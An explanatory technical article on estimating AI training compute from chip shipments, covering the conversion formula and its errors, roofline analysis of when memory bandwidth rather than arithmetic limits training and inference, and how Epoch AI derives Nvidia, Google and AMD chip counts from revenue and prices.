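# From AI chip shipments to training compute, and the role of memory bandwidth

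## What a chip count has to be converted into

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce one AI model. More chips allow more training compute, but the number shipped is only a rough guide to it. Some shipped chips are not yet installed in a building with electricity, many are used by companies that don't train large models, and those used in a training run do arithmetic at well below their rated speed.

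Forecasters accept this looseness because information about chips is available earlier than information about models. Chip designers report revenue every quarter, while a developer may not disclose the size of its next model. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, starts with a projected world stock equal to 100 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2027 and works down to single training runs. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

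The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. How much that matters to a government judging its rivals depends on what could be trained with those chips. Several governments also attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends this measure as easy to calculate and hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute will generally end up with a weaker model.

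For companies, the conversion is a matter of budgeting. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and chip time used to serve customers isn't available for training.

### Arithmetic and memory

Vendors quote the speed of an AI chip in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is a calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The rate depends on the number format, which sets how many bits store each number. Epoch AI notes that halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*) and at 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to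 8 or 4, which leaves little room to shrink them further.

The arithmetic units hold very little data, so the numbers they work on are stored in separate memory. Large AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Memory has a capacity, in bytes, and a bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can move between memory and the arithmetic units. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, according to the Nvidia figures in GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*.

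At its 8-bit peak, the H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Work has to use each byte many hundreds of times to keep the arithmetic units busy, a threshold engineers call the ridge point. If it uses each byte only once or twice, the units sit idle most of the time. Nvidia's later H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more than 40% more bandwidth, at 4.8 terabytes per second, so a count based on operations treats the two chips as equal.

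### Training a model and running it

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. In pre-training, the chips run large batches of text through the model, compare its guess at each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the guess. A chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens at once, so the speed of pre-training depends mostly on how fast the chips do arithmetic.

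Inference, or running a trained model, has two phases. During prefill, the chips process the user's whole prompt in one pass, so each weight they read is again used for many tokens. During decode, they generate the answer one token at a time and must reread the weights for each token. They must also read the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens. The cache avoids recomputing those results but grows with the length of the conversation. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory. If the weights and the cache fill that memory, the chip can generate at most about 42 tokens per second for each conversation, however fast its arithmetic is.

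Serving many users in one batch requires reading the weights only once per decoding step, but each user has a separate cache. In Dean's example of a hypothetical 2027 inference chip, the weights take up 5 terabytes and the caches for 440 conversations, each 20,000 tokens long, take up 11 terabytes in total. Every decoding step reads all 16 terabytes. Agents working through long tasks produce even longer conversations. Such sessions now dominate inference traffic, according to *AgentX InferenceXv3* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), whose benchmark runs to a million tokens of context.

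Reinforcement learning makes decode part of training. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training step makes the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference, so a chip's memory bandwidth limits this kind of training in a way it does not limit pre-training. The *Compute Forecast* puts post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, at 40% of a leading company's training compute in 2024 and 60% in 2026, shares that Dean labels a best guess.

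The size of a fleet therefore depends on the measure used. Epoch AI also tracks total memory bandwidth, multiplying shipments by the bandwidth of each chip. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, it converts the world's stock of two types of Blackwell chip into a capacity for serving requests, using the open model Kimi K2.6 as the test load. The measure also affects the growth rate. Epoch reported in *AI chips* in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× over a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6×.

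### The chain as a formula

For training, the yardstick is operations, and the conversion is a multiplication:

**training compute = chips in service × developer's share × run's share × peak FLOP/s per H100 × utilisation × seconds**

"Chips in service" covers all the working AI chips in the world, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip with twice the H100's peak rate counts as two. A plain count of units would mislead because chips differ in speed. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of those shipments doubled. The developer's share is the fraction of the world total that one company uses, whether it owns or rents the chips. The run's share is the fraction of that company's fleet working on the one model. Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that goes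 into operations the model strictly needs.

For a sense of scale, 100,000 H100s at work for four months come to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, by Dean's reckoning.

| Factor | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Chips in service | Revenue, chip prices, customs records and supply-chain models, less an allowance for chips not yet installed |
| Developer's share | Electrical capacity that developers disclose, cloud contracts, studies of individual data centres |
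| Run's share | Accounts and stock-market filings of a few developers |
| Peak FLOP/s per H100 | Nvidia's specification sheet |
| Utilisation | Measurements that developers publish about their own runs |
| Seconds | Training dates in model reports, or inference from release dates |

Only a chip's peak performance comes directly from a specification sheet. For AMD and Nvidia, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates the number of chips by dividing revenue by an estimated average price, and AMD does not report its AI chip revenue separately in most quarters. Estimates of a developer's fleet can be just as indirect. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* starts from the megawatts the company added in a year and divides them among Nvidia's chip models in proportion to Nvidia's sales some months earlier.

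### Sold and running, peak and achieved

Sales figures measure a flow, the chips sold each quarter, but a training run draws on the stock of chips in operation. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. At a steady 2.5×, the last twelve months of sales make up 60% of all the capacity ever sold, and the last twenty-four months make up 84%. Chips old enough to scrap are therefore a small share of the total, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* can leave out retirements without much error.

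Growth this fast makes installation delays matter more, because the newest chips are the largest part of the stock and also the part least likely to be running. A delay of one quarter reduces the total by a fifth, and a delay of two quarters reduces it by more than a third. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gets similar proportions from sales records, with about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were operating if the lag is one quarter and 12 million if it is two. Nobody knows which lag is more accurate. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to "within weeks" during 2025, but Nvidia may book a sale to a server maker well before any cloud company receives the chips.

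Peak speed must also be corrected, usually with model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations a run needs per second divided by the peak rate of the chips it occupies. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 15–35% for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning (5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix). Dean uses 40% for one chart and 30% in a table, a difference that alone shifts the answer by a third.

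A utilisation percentage also means little without its denominator. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) points out that this denominator is a peak that the vendor defines. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion useful operations per second has a utilisation of 40% against its 16-bit peak but 20% against its 8-bit peak. Anyone who takes the 40% from one source and the 8-bit peak from another will double their estimate of training compute.

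### How the errors multiply

With the peak fixed, five uncertain factors remain. Suppose each could be off by 1.5× in either direction, about the width of Epoch's 90% intervals for chip sales. If all five are too high or all are too low, the result is off by 1.5⁵, or 7.6×, so the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 58. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their combined spread on a logarithmic scale grows only with the square root of their number. That gives √5 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.91, or about 2.5× in either direction. An estimate of 10²⁷ operations would then have a range of 4 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁷.

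Real errors are rarely independent. Some cancel completely. If an analyst divides a fleet whose size is well known by an inflated world total, the resulting share is too small by the same factor, so multiplying the share by the total still gives the correct fleet size. But timing errors do not cancel. The relevant stock is the one that existed during the training run, and using the stock at the model's release date instead adds about 25% for every three months between the two.

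Skipping a conversion factor, where the evidence allows, can reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's fleet directly from disclosed electrical capacity, at 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That interval puts the product of chips in service and the developer's share within 1.4× of the central estimate. Two independent estimates, each accurate to within 1.5×, would have had a combined error of about 1.8×.

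### Two senses of "effective compute"

Below, "effective training compute" means the operations a training run performs, after subtracting capacity lost to idle chips, other uses and reduced speed. Much of the literature uses the phrase differently. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, effective compute is training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain, the factor by which better algorithms and data have reduced the operations needed to reach a given level of capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the term this way when it says that effective training compute from pre-training is growing over 10× a year. According to the estimate it draws on, raw operations grew 4–5× a year.

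The difference matters for chip counts because the efficiency gain is far less certain than anything in the formula, and may not be a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs: the transformer, which today's language models use, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The gain grew with the scale of the run, so a developer with more chips would appear to have better algorithms even if everyone used the same ones. The gain also depends on the baseline algorithm, since progress that looks exponential against one baseline can be zero against another. The models were tiny, so applying these results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation.

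Epoch AI's best guess for the gain is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Compounded over two years, that interval runs from 4× to 2,500×, so an error of 2.5× in the chip arithmetic would be small by comparison.

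## Theory of when arithmetic or memory is the limit

### The roofline model

A chip can do arithmetic and read memory at the same time, so a piece of work takes as long as the slower of the two. Suppose the work needs F operations and moves M bytes between memory and the arithmetic units. The arithmetic takes at least F ÷ peak FLOP/s, and the traffic takes at least M ÷ bandwidth. Dividing F by the longer of these times gives the highest speed the chip can reach:

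**attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

Arithmetic intensity is F ÷ M, the number of operations per byte moved. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) proposed the formula as a quick guide for programmers of the multicore processors of the time. On a graph of speed against intensity, the formula traces a slope that ends in a flat roof, hence the name. The two meet at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak ÷ bandwidth. M counts only bytes that travel to or from main memory. It excludes data that a program finds in the chip's cache, a small fast store next to the arithmetic units, so better use of the cache raises the intensity.

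At 16 bits, an H100 has a ridge point of 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte, half its 8-bit figure of 590. The H200's faster memory lowers the 16-bit figure to 206. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the ridge point. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses this convention and gives 299 for the H100 at 8 bits, which is equivalent to the 590 here apart from rounding.

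### Why the size of the batch matters

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying matrices of weights by the numbers that represent each token. For a matrix with m rows and n columns and a batch of B tokens, this takes 2Bmn operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight and token. At 16 bits, or two bytes per number, the chip reads 2mn bytes of weights and moves 2B(m + n) bytes of inputs and outputs. Therefore:

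**intensity = 2Bmn ÷ (2mn + 2B(m + n)) = 1 ÷ (1/B + 1/m + 1/n)**

Since m and n are usually in the thousands, the intensity for a small batch is almost exactly B. The table applies the formula to a 12,288 × 6,144 matrix on an H100.

| Tokens in the batch | Operations per byte | Highest speed, trillion FLOP/s | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 32 | 106 | 11% |
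| 128 | 124 | 416 | 42% |
| 318 | 295 | 989 | 100% |
| 2,048 | 1,365 | 989 | 100% |

The matrix comes from the training run of Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, which used batches of about 4 million tokens divided among 4,096 chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each chip multiplied a matrix of this size by 2,048 tokens at a time. The resulting intensity is more than four times what an H100 needs for arithmetic to be the limit, so faster memory would hardly have sped up these multiplications. The same reasoning covers the backward pass, in which the chips calculate how to adjust the weights, because it adds two multiplications of similar shape for each one in the forward pass.

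Using 8-bit numbers halves the bytes per weight and doubles the peak rate, so the break-even batch stays at about 295 tokens. If only the weights are in 8 bits and the arithmetic remains in 16, the break-even falls to about 150. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derives the general rule that the break-even batch equals bytes per weight × peak FLOP/s ÷ (2 × bandwidth). Until the batch reaches this size, a company serving a model can add users without slowing anyone down, which lowers the cost per token. Adding more users after that makes everyone wait longer and leaves the cost per token unchanged.

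### One model on one chip

A model with 70 billion weights stored in 8 bits each fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. To generate a token for a single user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes, which takes 20.9 milliseconds, so the user can receive at most 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token is 140 billion operations, two per weight, and takes 0.07 milliseconds at the 8-bit peak, so the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time.

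A second user adds another 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic but no extra reading of weights, so total output nearly doubles. If weights were the only traffic, output could keep growing this way up to 295 users, but the KV cache fills the free memory much sooner. Patel and Singh (2026) calculate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that Llama 3 70B, Meta's open model of this size, needs 1.3 gigabytes of cache for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. The weights leave 10 gigabytes free, enough for seven such conversations. Seven users together get just under 300 tokens per second, and the chip runs at about 2% of its peak.

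More memory capacity would raise total output but not the speed each user sees. With room for 295 conversations, the chip would read about 465 gigabytes at every step, and each user would receive about seven tokens per second. Services therefore spread a model over several chips to combine their bandwidth. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights and short conversations, the preferred setup in Erdil's model is seven H100s and a batch of 136.

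### The KV cache

Batching does not help with the KV cache, because users do not share it. Doubling the number of users doubles both the arithmetic and the bytes of cache to read, so the arithmetic intensity does not change.

The cache holds vectors called keys and values for every earlier token. A model's attention layers, which let a new token draw on earlier ones, contain many units called heads. In the original transformer, each head has its own keys and values, and each cached number is used in one multiplication and one addition. At 16 bits, this means two operations for two bytes, an intensity of 1. In grouped-query attention, a group of g heads shares the same keys and values, which makes the cache g times smaller and raises the intensity to g. Erdil finds group sizes of 4 to 12 in leading open models that use this design. With groups of that size, reading the cache limits attention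 on an H100 to 1% to 4% of peak, whatever the batch size.

For example, Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion weights, needs about 360 kilobytes of cache per token. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache to produce each new token. With more than about seven such users, they read more cache than weights, which take up 244 gigabytes. Erdil estimates that, at $2 per H100-hour, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million tokens generated, and a larger batch cannot reduce this cost.

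Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope et al., 2022) reports that sharing one set of keys and values among all the attention heads allowed contexts up to 32 times longer. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, instead stores a compressed vector for each token, which takes about 60 kilobytes per token. Attention then takes several times more arithmetic, and Erdil calculates that arithmetic often becomes its limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. Patel and Singh's statement that memory bandwidth limits attention during decode at any batch size is therefore true of the common designs but not of DeepSeek-V3's.

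Speculative decoding raises arithmetic intensity without changing the model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, reading its weights and cache once. If the large model accepts each drafted token with 80% probability, a draft of four yields about three tokens per pass. The gain depends on how predictable the text is, and Erdil estimates acceptance rates of 70% to 90%.

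### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models divide their feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, into separate blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The model can then have many more weights without much more arithmetic per token. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, say this helps training but makes inference harder, because all the experts must stay in memory. The weights of one such model, Llama 4 Maverick, take up 746 gigabytes, according to *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026), while a high-end GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory.

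With one user, the chips read less data from memory because they read only the experts that the token needs. This advantage disappears as the batch grows. If each token uses a fraction 1/s of the experts, chosen at random, a batch of B tokens uses on average a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/s)ᴮ of the experts. When each token uses 8 of 256 experts, one token needs 3% of them, 32 tokens need 64% and 100 tokens need 96%.

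By then the chips are reading nearly every expert, but each expert processes only 1/32 of the batch. To give each one the 295 tokens that an H100 needs, the batch must contain about 9,400 tokens. Training runs easily use batches this large. A service might not have enough simultaneous users to fill one, and even if it does, their caches may not fit in memory.

### Prefill

Prefill of a 2,000-token prompt uses each loaded weight for 2,000 tokens, as a batch of 2,000 would. The chip can also reuse the keys and values it loads for attention across many prompt tokens. This makes prefill resemble the forward pass of training, and arithmetic usually limits both. Short prompts are an exception, since 50 tokens processed alone have an intensity of about 50, well below the ridge point.

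Pope and colleagues reached 76% of peak arithmetic when processing large batches of input on Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights. Erdil's model gives a utilisation of about 17% for Llama 3 70B in short-context decode, and he expects 50% or more in prefill. An input token should therefore cost about a third as much as an output token. He notes that this is close to the ratio between OpenAI's input and output prices for GPT-4o. Companies often run prefill and decode on different servers, as Ma and Patterson point out, and could in principle choose different chips for each.

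### Total output and speed for one user

Memory bandwidth has less effect on how fast one user receives an answer than on how much a fleet can produce. When N chips share a model, each reads only part of the weights, but the chips must exchange partial results several times in every layer. Erdil's simplest calculation assumes four exchanges per layer, each lasting 2 × (√N − 1) microseconds. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, at 16 bits, the fastest arrangement is 26 H100s. Reading the weights then takes 1.6 milliseconds per token and the exchanges take 2.6 milliseconds, so the chips generate about 234 tokens per second.

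With the number of chips chosen in this way, the time per token falls roughly with the cube root of bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth saves only about 20%. Erdil checks this against chips made by Groq, which keep the weights in memory on the processor itself. They have up to 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth, 24 times the H100's, so they should be about 2.9 times faster (the cube root of 24). The fastest service on Groq chips was two to three times faster than the fastest on Nvidia's.

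This result applies to short conversations. In long ones, reading the cache limits the chips' total output, so a fleet with twice the bandwidth can serve nearly twice as many tokens. An estimate of how many users a fleet can serve therefore depends heavily on the assumed length of their conversations.

### Where memory limits training

Some training steps have very low intensity. Each layer adds its output to its input, and adding two 16-bit numbers takes one operation and moves six bytes. On an H100, this addition cannot exceed 0.06% of peak. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers, also has very low intensity.

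Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave these steps out of their model because the work they involve grows in proportion to the width of a layer, while the work of matrix multiplication grows with the square of the width. In a layer 12,288 numbers wide, one such addition requires about 0.0005% as many operations as the feed-forward multiplications, but it takes almost 1% as long if the numbers are moved to memory and back. A dozen such steps would noticeably slow the computation, so programmers merge them with the neighbouring multiplications to keep the numbers on the chip.

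Chips usually process their share of a batch in pieces, which also adds memory traffic because after each piece they read a running total of the adjustments to the weights, add to it and write it back. On an H100, arithmetic remains the limit only if each piece contains at least about 590 tokens, twice the break-even for reading the weights alone.

### Very large training runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that data movement will eventually slow pre-training as a whole. They assume that runs must finish in three months and that models train on 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of compute. A run with 100 times the compute then trains a model 10 times larger on 10 times as much text, and needs about 100 times as many chips.

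The developer has to divide the work among these chips by splitting the batch, the matrices, the sequence of layers or the set of experts. Splitting the batch or the matrices into more parts gives each chip smaller multiplications, which have lower arithmetic intensity, and makes the chips exchange more data per operation. Splitting the layers also makes the multiplications smaller, because the batch has to pass through the layers in small pieces to keep every chip busy.

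A larger batch would help, but only up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra tokens hardly improve each update to the weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Under that assumption, a run with 100 times the compute can use a batch only about twice as large.

They define efficient scaling as ending when utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. In their simulations, H100s reach this threshold at 2 × 10²⁸ operations for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The table gives the threshold under other assumptions. NVLink connects the eight H100s in a server and has nine times the bandwidth per chip of the network between servers.

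| Assumption | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink between all chips and delays cut tenfold | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The batch-size assumption matters even more. A study by DeepSeek, the developer of DeepSeek-V3, found that the best batch size grows with about the cube root of compute. With that rule, the threshold for a dense model rises to 3 × 10³³, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Their simplified formula is also very sensitive to its other inputs. For example, doubling the length of the run to six months quadruples the threshold. They consider the formula accurate only to within one or two powers of ten.

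A training run can still grow past the threshold. While bandwidth is the limit, utilisation falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips still gives about 1.6 to 1.7 times as much work. Delay is a harder limit, because a matrix multiplication and the communication around it take at least about 9 microseconds, however small the matrix. With 100 layers and four sequential multiplications in each, every adjustment of the weights takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows about 2 billion adjustments in three months. With 4 million tokens in each batch, this is enough to train a model of about 4 × 10¹⁴ weights using 2 × 10³¹ operations, beyond which extra chips do not help.

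These limits are well above the size of current runs. Dean puts the output of 100,000 H100s over four months at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. At the same utilisation, a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would take about nine million H100s, nearly half of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates had been sold by the end of 2025. A run of 10³⁰ operations would cost over a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024, so cost may well limit training runs before bandwidth does. Forecasters do not need to lower the utilisation factor to account for these limits in runs of around 10²⁷ operations.

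The thresholds vary by chip, and newer chips do not automatically raise them. For dense models, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁸ on Nvidia's older A100 and slightly lower on the H100, because arithmetic speed per server more than tripled between the two while the bandwidth between servers only doubled.

### The widening gap

Memory bandwidth has long grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Between 2012 and 2022, according to Ma and Patterson, the peak speed of Nvidia's GPUs in 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold, so the ridge point rose almost fivefold. The trend is similar for the shorter numbers used in AI. The specifications that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph collected imply a 16-bit ridge point of 139 operations per byte for Nvidia's V100, 200 for the A100 and 295 for the H100. A batch of 140 tokens that keeps a V100's arithmetic units fully occupied would therefore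 leave those of an H100 idle more than half the time.

Shorter number formats speed up arithmetic, but they also reduce memory traffic if the weights and the cache use them too, so these gains put less strain on memory bandwidth. The gap that matters is therefore the one between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth at a fixed format.

Chip designers can narrow the gap by adding more or faster memory, as Nvidia did with the H200. A stack of HBM delivered 128 gigabytes per second in 2013, and the 2026 version delivers 2,048. Nvidia has also increased the number of stacks, from four on the V100 to eight on its latest chips. But Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM per unit of bandwidth rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while for ordinary DDR4 memory it fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025. They attribute the rise to the difficulty of manufacturing taller stacks and expect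 the price gap to keep growing.

If they are right, a fleet's decode capacity will grow more slowly than its total FLOP/s unless companies buy chips with more memory bandwidth or use models with smaller caches. Its pre-training capacity will continue to follow total FLOP/s more closely.

### Ceilings and achieved speeds

The roofline gives a chip's maximum speed, but ordinary software may run far below it. Williams and colleagues give the example of an AMD Opteron processor with a peak of 17.6 billion operations per second. A program with an uneven mix of additions and multiplications could reach at most 8.8 billion, and one that also failed to keep several instructions in progress at once could reach only 2.2 billion, an eighth of the peak. The processor's memory bandwidth fell from 15 to 2.7 gigabytes per second when programmers left out three optimisations.

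Even good software usually falls short of peak figures. Erdil assumes that an H100 can sustain at most 70% of its rated arithmetic speed, partly because it slows down when hot, and 75% of its rated bandwidth. These reductions are nearly equal, so the ridge point hardly changes, but every speed calculated from the specification sheet falls by a quarter or more. The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example would produce 36 tokens per second instead of 48.

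A roofline for one chip also leaves out the connections between chips. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPUs with several newer kinds of accelerator and found that running a model such as Llama 3.1 70B took between 2 and 576 of them, depending on how much memory each had. Groq's chips were among the best for decode when the calculation left out communication, but not when it included the time that so many chips spend exchanging data.

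## Counting the chips from sales, prices and customs records

No large AI chip designer regularly publishes how many chips it ships, so outsiders have to estimate the number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group does this for six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Each estimate depends on what the company discloses. Nvidia discloses the most, which makes the estimate of the world total more reliable, since its chips accounted for over 60% of all AI computing power in January 2026.

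### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports quarterly revenue for its data centre division and splits it into compute and networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect chips. Epoch AI starts from the compute figure, which rose from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Software and cloud services accounted for about $2 billion of this revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI counts 95–99% of the total as hardware.

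The next step is to divide the revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives often give partial figures when they discuss results with investors. For example, they put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter ending in January 2025 and at "nearly 70%" of compute revenue for the following quarter. Epoch AI estimates the remaining shares from such remarks, launch dates and Nvidia's sales to China. It treats the H100 and H200 as one product because Nvidia never reported them separately.

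Dividing each model's revenue by its price then gives a chip count. Nvidia has no public price list for these products, so Epoch AI uses press reports and analysts' estimates to set a price range for each chip and year. For the H100 and H200, the range is $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025.

Nvidia's revenue per chip can differ from the price a customer pays. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, and one cost breakdown put the price of an eight-GPU H100 server 38% above that of the GPUs alone. But companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers and receive the revenue from the other parts. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72, which the research firm SemiAnalysis prices at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Part of that is networking revenue, and part goes to other manufacturers. Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000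 for the B200, the first version of Blackwell, and calls the width of this range "somewhat unprincipled".

### One quarter worked through

In the quarter from February to April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, a slower chip it designed for China under the US export rules. This was about 13% of its compute revenue, so compute revenue must have been about $35 billion. Subtracting 3% for software and cloud services leaves $34 billion. Blackwell's 70% share of that is $23.8 billion. Subtracting the Blackwell and H20 sales leaves $5.6 billion for the H100 and H200.

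| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Chips at the middle price | Range from price alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200) | $23.8 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 640,000 | 570,000–720,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.6 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 220,000 | 190,000–250,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 400,000 | 350,000–460,000 |

The total is about 1.26 million chips. Almost a third of them are H20s, but an H20 has only 15% of the H100's rated speed, so the H20s add 60,000 H100e.

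The H100 and H200 figure is the least certain of the three because it is a remainder. If Blackwell's share were 65% instead of 70%, the money left for the older chips would rise from $5.6 billion to $7.3 billion, and their number would rise by 30%. The same change would lower the Blackwell count by only 7%.

Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not match calendar quarters. Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter, so it assigns two thirds of these chips to the first calendar quarter of 2025 and one third to the second. When sales are growing, this assumption dates some chips slightly too early.

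Epoch AI publishes a central estimate with a 90% interval for most chips and quarters. In its January 2026 data, the central estimate for the H100 and H200 in the last quarter of 2024 is 680,000, with an interval of 580,000 to 800,000. For Google's TPU v5e, it is 300,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 440,000. The upper end of the interval is 1.4 times the lower end for the Nvidia chips and 2.4 times for the Google chip.

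### The check against Nvidia's own count

In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave shipment totals that allow a direct test. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, both figures excluding China. Each Blackwell chip is a package that joins two dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, and Huang was counting dies. His Blackwell figure is therefore equal to 3 million packages, the unit that everyone else counts and prices.

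Misreading it would double the Blackwell count, but checking the count against prices can catch the mistake. The Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's model come to roughly $100 billion of revenue at the middle of its price ranges. Spread over 6 million packages, that would be about $17,000 each, well below the $30,000 to $40,000 that Huang had said the B200 would cost.

| | Huang's figure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
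|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |

Rounding does not explain the Blackwell gap, since 2.54 million packages contain about 5 million dies, not 6 million. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $8 billion. Reassigning that revenue would add about 210,000 Blackwells and close a little less than half of the gap.

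Lower prices could explain the rest. Dividing the same $100 billion by 3 million chips gives about $33,000 each, at the bottom of the B200 price range. Epoch AI priced every Blackwell as part of a system that also includes Nvidia's processors, but chips sold without them cost less. It may also have overestimated the share of the newer, more expensive B300.

The Hopper result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. Epoch AI raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's count, so the model was bound to come closer to 4 million. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, whereas Epoch AI's split of the accounts gives Hopper about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. The $26 billion difference may come partly from servers, software and the L40, a lesser chip that the model leaves out, as well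 as from rounding in Huang's figures.

The Blackwell estimate had no such adjustment, and its error was 15%, which is good for a count built from press reports of prices. The 15% figure is for the total over the whole generation, where errors for single quarters can cancel out.

### Google and AMD

Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI starts from the accounts of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and charges Google for them. Broadcom had $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year, and its executives said custom processors made up about 65% of such revenue. That gives $13 billion, of which Epoch AI assigns roughly $12 billion to Google. The growth of Google's capital spending and outside analysts' models point to similar amounts.

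The price is harder to establish, because only Google and Broadcom know it. Epoch AI adds up what each TPU costs to make, including the silicon, the memory, the packaging and the power supply, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

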